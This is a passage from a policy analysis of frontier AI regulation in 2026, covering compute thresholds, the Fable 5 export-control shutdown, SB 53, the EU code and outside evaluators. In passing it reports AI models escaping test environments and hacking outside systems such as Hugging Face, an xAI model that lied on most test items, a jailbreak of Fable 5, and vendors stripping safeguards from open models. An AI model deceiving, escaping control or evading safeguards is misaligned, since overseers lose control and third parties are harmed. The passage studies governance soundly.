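| Figure with regular revision | Better, if evidence decides the changes | Harder to aim just below a moving line | Lower over time, but each review invites a new campaign |
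| Company revenue | Spares small firms but ignores danger | Hard if affiliates count | Low among small developers |
| Measured ability | Closest to the harm | A developer can test half-heartedly or hide an ability | Low if developers trust the test |

The EU's presumption gives developers a chance to influence the decision, which mattered in the nursing-home study. But the developer has to prove that its model is an exception, and if the Commission rejects nearly every argument, the procedure could cause more resentment than having no procedure. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, which deters evasion but means a developer can no longer be sure it is exempt just by calculating its compute.

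Revising the threshold raises the same difficulty. Erben and colleagues propose reviewing it twice a year or having it move automatically, for example to one-tenth of the largest known training run. An automatic formula leaves less to lobby over. However, a company could then gain or lose duties because of a rival's training run, and might not know when it starts its own run which rules will apply. California's agency has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered. A drafter could address that concern by applying each new threshold only to training runs that start after it is published.

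A revenue test reassures small developers more than any other test, but it is the worst guide to which models are dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. If it passes one, developers who have come to see their exemption as a freedom could react strongly to losing it. The change would be less of a shock if legislators said from the start that the exemption depends on current evidence.

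Measured ability is arguably the fairest test of who should be covered, but a developer cannot measure it before training the model, and the tests cost money. Compute can be estimated earlier and at little cost. This is why *Beyond Training* treats a compute line as a useful first screen and not as a complete system of regulation. A drafter could require developers above the line to notify the regulator and run a short set of tests, and reserve the heavier duties for models that show a dangerous ability. A developer with a large but harmless model could then quickly show that the heavier duties should not apply, and one that refused even the short tests would find it harder to claim that it was defending a principle. The regulator would still need the power to test a suspicious model below the line, and should publish its reasons whenever it uses that power.

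## Deciding what is forbidden: restrictions on release

A developer whose model passes a compute threshold can normally still release it after meeting some duties. A release restriction removes that freedom, temporarily or permanently, and is probably the kind of AI rule most likely to provoke defiance. It is a prohibition, and in the British experiments people resented prohibitions more than positive duties that required the same conduct. It also forbids something many developers admire, so publishing a banned model might raise someone's standing among programmers in a way that filing a test report late would not.

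Defying a restriction on release also does more damage than defying other rules. If a company withholds a report, a regulator can fine it and still get the report, but the regulator can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

Suppose 50 developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each has a 2% chance of defying a ban, whatever the others do. Under a reporting duty that would mean 98% compliance, which would please most regulators. A ban on publishing works only if nobody defies it, and the chance of that is

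0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

so the ban fails 64% of the time. If better drafting halves each developer's chance of defiance, the ban still fails 39% of the time. But if only three developers can build the model, the failure rate is about 6%, even at the original 2%. A ban on open release therefore has its best chance while very few developers can make the model in question, and careful wording cannot rescue one that comes too late.

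The American cases from 2026 test only parts of this argument. They concern two models that a company kept on its own servers, a restriction that officials were only considering, and products that no federal rule forbids. The evidence comes from companies' statements and from journalists who often relied on unnamed officials. It shows how firms behave but gives very little information about how individual developers feel.

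### The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order that set up voluntary vetting of new models. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defending computer systems. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, pointed out in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement and that its testing programme did not exist yet. Anthropic therefore did not formally need permission. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection.

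On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, warned the administration that its own researchers had "jailbroken" Fable 5, meaning they had found a way round its safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials. The two sides describe the next day differently.

Officials say they spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). A senior official said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company had not taken the request seriously enough. Trust was already low after a separate dispute with the Pentagon. According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed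 us* (2026), officials had also threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, because a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to Mythos. In the same article, a source close to Anthropic said the company had ended that access without needing a threat.

People close to Anthropic say the company got a phone call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. They told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. But Amodei did argue to officials that the weakness was limited and specific, unlike a full jailbreak that would remove every restriction, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

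These accounts agree on more than their tone suggests. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, Anthropic disputed the danger, and the model stayed online well past the 90 minutes. The accounts differ on whether Anthropic also refused to repair the flaw. An engineer may call a flaw minor as a technical judgment, and the official on the call may hear a refusal. A written request that names the flaw, the remedy and the legal authority for the request would leave less room for conflicting memories of the call.

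At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the two models. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. the public had lost access to Fable 5. The Associated Press called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, ABC News, 2026).

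The same night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it was complying with the directive but disagreed with it. It said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law.

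Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic never conceded that the flaw was serious. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model the company tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report.

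| What Anthropic did | Legal duty at the time | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Released Fable 5 on 9 June | None, since vetting was voluntary | Lawful conduct |
| Kept the models online on 12 June after officials asked it to withdraw them | None that either side has described | Refusal of a request, which is lawful opposition |
| Refused to fix the flaw, according to Sacks | None that either side has described | Refusal of a request, if it happened |
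| Switched off both models that evening | The Commerce Department's order | Compliance |
| Criticised the order in public | The order remained in force | Protest |
| Added a filter and made commitments | The order remained in force until 30 June | Compliance, with some bargaining |

Even if Sacks is right, the alleged refusal came before the order, so Anthropic did not defy it. Officials still felt that the company had broken an understanding. They complained to Axios that it had failed to "honor" the executive order, and sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear this release would be the order's first test. A company cannot tell from the text of a voluntary scheme that officials intend to punish it for declining to take part. If they do intend that, the scheme is mandatory in practice, and its text should say so.

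The episode counts against the idea that release restrictions provoke defiance in frontier companies. The order was sudden, gave almost no reasons and cut Anthropic's own foreign staff off from their tools, yet the company obeyed within five hours. Its competitors did not support it either, and several companies had reported the problem to the government, which is the opposite of a countervailing norm. One person familiar with the order told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not dare to cross the White House afterwards. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also notes that two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners when asked. Fear of similar treatment is a likely reason, though OpenAI had agreed to the voluntary vetting before the order.

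The order won Anthropic sympathy from people who had little reason to offer it. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who thought Anthropic had spent years inviting controls on AI, still called the order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, instead blamed Amodei's "fear mongering". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes both. A writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected in an essay on free speech that the administration had not publicly explained the shutdown. If Anthropic had refused to obey, it could have used both objections to the order. An order that one company obeys can therefore still give the next company a justification for refusing.

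Anthropic could comply only because people used Fable 5 through its servers. If it had published the weights on 9 June, people around the world would have had copies three days later, and the company could have done nothing about them. An open-weight developer that receives such an order may look defiant when it is unable to obey.

### The open letter on open-weight models

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia and 24 other companies published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models too soon. Chow (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that speculation was growing that the administration might do so, partly for national security and partly to counter the popularity of Chinese models. The signatories wanted the United States to build a strong open ecosystem of its own and warned that restrictions could "stifle competition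 or drive innovation overseas".

Some arguments for open models hold regardless of who is arguing. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep patients' records in the building. Free models also lower costs for people who could not afford to build on a commercial one. But the companies that signed the open-weights letter had plenty to gain. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) observed that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. They included chipmakers, server vendors and cloud operators, which earn more when customers run models themselves. Software firms also signed, and they can build on a free model instead of paying a rival for a closed one. So did venture funds, and many of the start-ups they back depend on free models.

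The arguments may still be right, but the letter is weak evidence that developers in general consider a restriction illegitimate, because all twenty-five companies behind it would lose money from one. The same plea from researchers who gain nothing from open models would be stronger evidence.

OpenAI and Google, which signed late, acted against part of their commercial interest, because both sell closed models that compete with free ones. But signing committed them to nothing, and both also release some open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, although it said it opposed a ban. It has no open-weight models to protect and has argued for powers to block dangerous releases, so its absence fits both self-interest and concern about safety. The public record does not show which mattered more.

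The companies that signed the letter were not defying a restriction, because none existed. The arguments in Chow's account are also about consequences, such as harm to American competitiveness. Someone who opposes a rule for that reason has lost a policy debate if it passes, whereas someone who believes the state has no right to stop people publishing still has a reason to publish. A regulator trying to anticipate defiance should look for that belief about rights, and the letter offers little evidence that the companies hold it.

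A US limit on Chinese open-weight models would bind Americans who host, sell or use them, because the Chinese developers are out of its reach. Cloud companies and large websites would probably obey, as cryptocurrency exchanges did when the Treasury banned Tornado Cash. Ordering individuals to delete copies they had lawfully downloaded could provoke a reaction like that of Digg's users. A limit on new commercial services would give them less to rebel against. This is an inference from older cases about files that were far easier to share.

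### Models sold with their safeguards removed

Some firms openly market AI models that will answer requests other models refuse. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes an American start-up that took a Chinese open-weight model, removed many of its safeguards and began selling the result within about a month of the original's release. The original developer could not prevent this. An open release is hard to undo because other people can change what the model will do as well as copy it.

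Selling such a model may be reckless, but it is not defiance if it breaks no rule. When Wright was writing, in September 2026, no federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards, and the administration's voluntary vetting scheme exempted open-source models. A firm could still reject a social norm, in this case the expectation among large developers that a model should refuse dangerous requests.

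That rejection still matters to someone drafting a rule, because it suggests that some people would already welcome defiance. The start-up's advertising presents refusals as an annoyance, and many customers had complained when Fable 5 declined harmless questions about biology or cybersecurity. Some of them have a real need, because they test computer systems for weaknesses and a cautious filter can't easily distinguish that work from an attack. If a later law banned these models outright, sellers could say that they were defending honest security researchers, and some researchers might agree. A law that gave verified testers access to suitable models would weaken that argument.

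Sellers accept some limits. A spokesperson for the start-up told Wright that its models would not describe child sexual abuse or self-harm. A ban on a few uses that even these sellers condemn could therefore meet less resistance than a general duty to refuse anything risky. Delay would make any ban harder to introduce, because each month of lawful sales gives more customers a freedom they could resent losing.

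### The case for a power to block models

Penalties work badly against harms that nobody can repair. If someone uses a newly released model to spread a dangerous disease, a fine on its developer comes too late for the victims and may exceed what the developer can pay. A government that can act before release, or soon after it, may prevent the harm. The argument for acting early is strongest for open-weight models, which no one can recall, but it also applies to a hosted model that could do great damage in a few days.

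Anthropic made this case for itself two days before the June order. Its policy framework called for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous models, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Amodei also wanted compulsory testing by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

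In October the press obtained a draft federal bill in which Anthropic had put these ideas into legal language. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department.

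Much of the draft seems to respond to the June order, in which officials acted within a day and gave few reasons. The draft would require officials to prove their case and go before a judge. The June order would probably have failed under these rules, because a bypass that exposed minor flaws, which other models could also find, is far less serious than an imminent billion-dollar attack.

Safety advocates thought the draft protected Anthropic too well. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the court would decide every question "without deference" to either the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to weigh how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving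 the model available. Hashim preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would set standards for the evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves.

The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle than the harm thresholds. Suppose an evaluator estimates that a model has a 1% chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people in the next two years. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, twenty times the threshold, but a judge could reasonably decide that such a distant and unlikely attack was not imminent. A drafter who wants a court to block such models would have to specify how likely and how soon the harm must be.

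Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legal language at policymakers' request and left out some of what the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws but made no such promise about the court test.

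Anthropic's proposal for California was similar but covered more of a company's work. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom dated 15 October, Anthropic proposed that evaluators report risks to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model if catastrophic harm seemed near. The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI sent recommendations that supported shutdown controls and in-house auditors, but not court orders to block models. Two of the largest developers therefore disagree, openly and lawfully, about the most coercive power in the proposal. Anthropic's support shows that a frontier company can accept a release restriction in principle, at least when it has helped to design the procedure.

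### Four ways to stop a release

The form of a restriction affects how favourably other people would view a developer's refusal to comply. No study has compared these forms among developers, so the judgements in the table are inferences from the 2026 cases and the earlier technology rules.

| Form | What a developer who refused could say | What would weaken that defence | Could refusal look principled? |
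|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained order | "Nobody has told us what the danger is" | A summary of the evidence, even if the details stay secret | Very easily |
| Court injunction | "The judge misunderstood the technology" | Published reasons, a hearing and an appeal | With difficulty for a company, more easily for a hobbyist |
| Staged access | "Officials are choosing who may use our model" | Public criteria and a date for wider release | Easily if the choices look political |
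| Licence | "I should not need permission to publish" | Clear standards, a deadline and a right of appeal | Easily for open-weight developers |

An unexplained order has the advantage of speed. Officials may also have good reasons to keep quiet, since describing a jailbreak in detail could teach people to use it. But they can usually say what kind of harm they fear and what would satisfy them. In June, they could have said publicly that they were worried about cyberattacks and would lift the order once Anthropic blocked a particular technique, without describing the technique.

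A court injunction makes refusal harder to defend because a judge with no stake in the dispute has heard both sides. Its authority is limited, though. *2600* responded to a court order by linking to other copies of the DVD program. An injunction is most useful against a company that wants to keep doing business under the same courts. It is also slow unless the law allows for emergencies. Legislators could let a judge freeze a release for a few days on limited evidence and require a full hearing before any extension.

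Staged access gives a developer part of what it wants and a reason to cooperate to get the rest. Mythos 5 returned to approved American organisations four days before the government lifted all the controls. The weak point is the choice of who gets access first. Just Security describes a climate of suspicion that senior officials pick favourites, and a company left off the list would have a grievance that outsiders could easily understand. Staging also suits hosted models much better than open-weight ones. A developer can let 20 laboratories study its weights, but any of them could leak a copy, and the developer could then no longer limit who has the model.

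A licence applies to every developer and can set out its standards in advance, so no developer need feel singled out. But it also prevents developers from publishing until officials respond, and the most effective legal challenge to the encryption controls rested on similar grounds. Frontier companies might accept a licence as a normal part of doing business. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government, which amounts to a licence with no published standard and no appeal. A formal licence would be easier to obey and harder to denounce than this informal requirement.

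Open-weight models need a different sequence, because a court ruling after publication comes too late. A drafter could require developers of the most capable models to give notice some weeks before they publish the weights, and let them go ahead unless the regulator persuades a court to intervene. Most developers would then have a positive duty that ends after a few weeks, and only a few would ever face a ban. A developer determined to defy the rule could still publish without notice, but she would have to explain why she had denied everyone the chance to check the model first, which is harder to defend than refusing to ask for permission.

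## Deciding what is required: evaluations and published safety plans

Requiring companies to test a model and publish a safety plan takes away less of their freedom than restricting its release. Refusing these requirements also earns little admiration, because a company that keeps its safety plan secret seems to have something to hide. Drafters of these rules should therefore worry less about open defiance than about documents that arrive late, contain little, or meet the rule's wording but not its purpose. Most of the evidence shows how firms behave and comes from their own documents and a campaign group's complaints. One experiment tested people with experience as developers.

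### Which document, by when, and who checks it

SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both call for a safety framework, a report on each new model and prompt reports of serious incidents. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) with the safety chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The table's EU deadlines for model and incident reports come from BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

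| | SB 53 (large companies) | EU code (companies that sign) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year. Explain any major change within 30 days | Finish it at least two weeks before release, and give the AI Office the full text within five business days |
| Report on each model | Publish it by the day of release | Send it to the AI Office before release |
| Risks from use inside the company | Send the state a confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Run lighter tests throughout development |
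| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within two days for major damage to critical infrastructure, or five for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Who checks | Nobody routinely. The Attorney General can sue | The AI Office |

SB 53 lets a large company choose its own tests. The company must describe how it assesses the risk of a catastrophe, meaning one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and then do what it has described. The EU code specifies more of what a company must do. A company that signs it must carry out a full risk assessment before release and, at least once a year, review whether it has followed its own framework and record the reasons for any lapse.

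Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to learn when a company breaks its safety commitments. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's requirements. The EU instead relies on officials, who can read a company's whole safety framework, while the public may see only a summary.

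A company that writes the promises the law will enforce has a reason to promise less. Suppose each promised test has a 5% chance of being missed in the rush before a launch. A company that promises 20 tests will miss one on average, for an expected fine of up to $1 million. A company that promises four will miss 0.2 on average, for an expected fine of up to $200,000. The first company faces the larger expected fine even though it runs 19 tests on average and the second runs fewer than four. Fines this small may not worry a large company, but critics can also publicise each missed test as a violation.

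### From voluntary promises to law

Companies were publishing safety frameworks before any law required them. In 2023 the White House obtained safety commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined the next year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had disclosed about keeping eight commitments. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero there. These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would also have scored zero.

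At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Most did publish something. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues graded 12 of the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries where accidents can be disastrous, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored only 52%. The low scores show that the frameworks were thin, but they aren't evidence of broken promises, because the companies had never promised to meet these criteria.

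xAI's record includes both a late document and a disputed promise. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, recounts that its first draft, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. The fuller version came six months after the deadline and said that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, so her account is a critic's.

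SB 53 made this voluntary practice mandatory. California's legislators wrote that the major developers had already made published frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on this approach and lists similar bills in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. SB 53 probably met less opposition from the largest companies because it mostly held them to promises they had already made and required the same of their less careful rivals.

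Concessions also reduced the opposition. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), lawmakers tried to satisfy critics by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and making companies' assessments of internal use confidential. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Each change gave companies less to object to but also left the state less able to tell whether they were complying.

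As frameworks became enforceable, two companies separated their legal documents from their more ambitious ones. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a new, much thinner framework just before SB 53 took effect and kept its detailed safety policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI did something similar in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to meet "baseline legal requirements". Its older Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go further.

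Gallagher thinks Anthropic treated the law as an exercise in promising as little as possible. A kinder explanation is that researchers need to revise a detailed safety policy often and do not want every experiment to carry legal risk. Under either explanation, the law can discourage a company from making its best promises binding. The company may still care about safety as much as before and only be wary of putting its promises in a legal document, so this is not necessarily crowding out.

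Anthropic also weakened its voluntary policy in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had given in to it. Such accounts from inside a developer are rare, and this one suggests that a company should not be the only judge of a test whose result could halt its own work.

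### Who signed the European code, and why

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The table covers the frontier companies and Mistral.

| Company | Decision in 2025 | Objections at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Signed everything | No outright rejection of the code | Formal requests for documents after their agents broke into other systems |
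| Google | Signed everything | Parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences | Still listed as a signatory in September 2026 |
| Mistral | Signed everything | Wanted the AI Act postponed by two years | Also signed the later code on marking AI output |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Other parts harm innovation, and the copyright rules go too far | Must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties |
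| Meta | Refused | Legal uncertainty, and measures that go beyond the Act | Still absent in September 2026, but signed the later code on marking AI output |

The Commission promised companies that signed the code less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company approves of the code. Signing did not protect OpenAI and Anthropic from the Commission's formal requests.

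xAI's partial signature is more informative, because the company distinguished between safety and everything else. It said the Act and the code had a part that "promotes AI safety", but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). If the code had come as a single document, xAI might have refused all of it. Dividing a rule into chapters lets a company reject one part without turning against the rest, and shows the regulator which part it dislikes.

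Meta complained that the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in Kroet), which was an objection to the regulator's authority and not only to the burden of complying. That objection could have justified defiance if the code had been compulsory. The other four frontier companies all signed at least the safety chapter, so Meta's refusal did not start a boycott. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

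### OpenAI's change of position on SB 53

In 2025 OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count as compliance with California's SB 53, but a year later it asked the state to strengthen the law. News reports said OpenAI had fought the law, though the Assembly committee's summary listed two trade groups as outright opponents and did not mention OpenAI.

The first public accusation that a company had broken the law came in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating required extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards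 only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

OpenAI disclosed in late July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, but SB 53 did not require the company to report it. The law covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, one of the limits lawmakers accepted to win over critics. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the gap a mistake.

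On 21 August OpenAI asked California to close this gap. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls OpenAI the first major developer to seek changes to the law. The company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to better protect their internal systems from those models. It defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

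Three weeks later the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. In its new legal framework, OpenAI had said it would place models in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no tiers in the reports on any of OpenAI's major releases since May, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control.

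OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and that the new framework explained how its existing practices fit the law. The framework gives the company some room to argue this, because it says that OpenAI estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But SB 53 also requires a company to publish summaries of the risk assessments it carries out under its framework. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary if it assessed the risk of losing control of Astra, and if it didn't assess that risk, it has to explain how it followed the framework. Only the Attorney General can go to court over whether OpenAI complied.

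The dispute is over whether OpenAI did what it promised, and it arose partly because the company worded the promise itself. None of this was defiance, because OpenAI never claimed a right to disobey. It doesn't look much like evasion either, since anyone could open the reports and see that the tiers were missing.

OpenAI's request in August could reflect a changed norm, a reaction to the accident, or strategy. A reaction to the accident seems more likely, because the request came about a month after the hack and its narrow definition described almost exactly what had happened. OpenAI might not have made the request if the models had stayed in their test environment.

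There is also some evidence that OpenAI's request was strategic. OpenAI had proposed a federal framework that would displace state AI laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that if Congress displaced those laws first, they could be gone before a federal system was ready to replace them. A company that hopes state law will later be displaced risks little by asking to strengthen it now. The new duty would also bind Anthropic and Meta, which disclosed similar escapes within days, so accepting it would not put OpenAI at a disadvantage to them.

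A changed norm is harder to demonstrate. Three companies disclosed incidents that California did not require them to report, as they would if they had come to expect such openness from one another. But they may have expected the news to come out anyway, since the victim of a hack can publicise it. OpenAI would provide better evidence by supporting duties that burden it more than its rivals, or by including full risk tiers in its next model report. On current evidence, the accident explains most of the change, and strategy may have made the request easier to approve.

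### How developers respond to a written policy

The best direct evidence on developers concerns how they explain AI systems to users. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, studied 194 graduate students on a software engineering and machine learning course. Most had some experience as developers or data scientists, and 29% of the students on the course had held such a job in industry. Each spent about eight hours writing two explanations for a device that checks eye photographs for damage caused by diabetes. One described the whole system, and the other explained an individual result to a patient.

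In the first experiment, 124 participants received a policy to follow and assessed their own compliance. Some got one sentence of requirements and others a detailed list. Some versions of the policy stated a purpose, either preserving people's dignity or helping humans and AI work together, and others stated none. Neither the detail nor the purpose made much difference. Participants tended to write what they already knew how to write, and often claimed to have complied when they plainly had not.

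In the second experiment, 70 participants received the detailed policy, and their grades depended on following it. Compliance rose on almost every requirement, but only 47.1% explained how to report misuse or harm, and only 20% said what personal data the device had used. The explanations did not become much clearer. The researchers judged that 87.7% of those written for patients required knowledge of machine learning in the first experiment, and 85.7% did in the second. Across both experiments, only four explanations for patients met the required reading level.

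Enforcement did help with one problem. When participants explained the whole system, they paid more attention to how nurses would use the device, because the graded requirements made them write about its limits and possible harms. A duty can therefore improve a document's substance if it requires something specific that developers would otherwise leave out.

The comparison between the two experiments is imperfect because they took place in different semesters and the researchers told participants who their readers would be only in the second. But the researchers left one of the original requirements out of the second experiment, and compliance with it did not rise. This suggests that enforcement, rather than a more able class, caused the other improvements. The groups that received different purposes had only 17 to 26 members each, so the first experiment could have missed a modest effect.

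The study did not measure reactance. One participant complained that engineers should spend their time on systems instead of documents, but most seem to have failed because they did not know how to write for patients. Regulators could easily mistake this kind of failure for resistance. A higher fine would not have taught these participants to write clearly, but good examples and a trial reader might have. The results may apply to safety reports, which also require developers to explain technical findings to outsiders, but a frontier company can hire specialists, which the students did not have.

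### Who should do the testing

If developers misjudge their own compliance even in a homework exercise, a company with billions of dollars at stake needs someone else to check its tests. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) writes that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own precautions and lets the government verify what they say, but concludes that California still needs better ways to assess models. The main alternatives to self-testing are assessment by outsiders who work inside the company and testing by the government.

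Late in 2026, two frontier companies began to admit outside assessors. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to its employees'. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. It can't veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

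| Who tests | Main advantage | Main weakness | Likely form of resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Knows the model best and can test early | Gains from a reassuring result | Thin tests and vague reports |
| Embedded assessors | See internal work and can publish what they find | Depend on access that the company grants | A narrow scope, delays or redactions |
| Government | Can apply the same test to every company and compel access | Has few staff, and lacks agreed tests for some dangers | Lobbying, lawsuits or minimal cooperation |

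An embedded assessor with access to OpenAI's records could have helped in the dispute over the missing risk tiers by saying whether the company had assessed the risk and withheld the result, or had not assessed it at all. Engineers may also resent an assessor less than an official, because many assessors are researchers like themselves. But an assessor who hopes for continued access, or for a job at the company, may soften a report. Both AI companies also invited their assessors voluntarily, whereas a bank has to accept its examiners.

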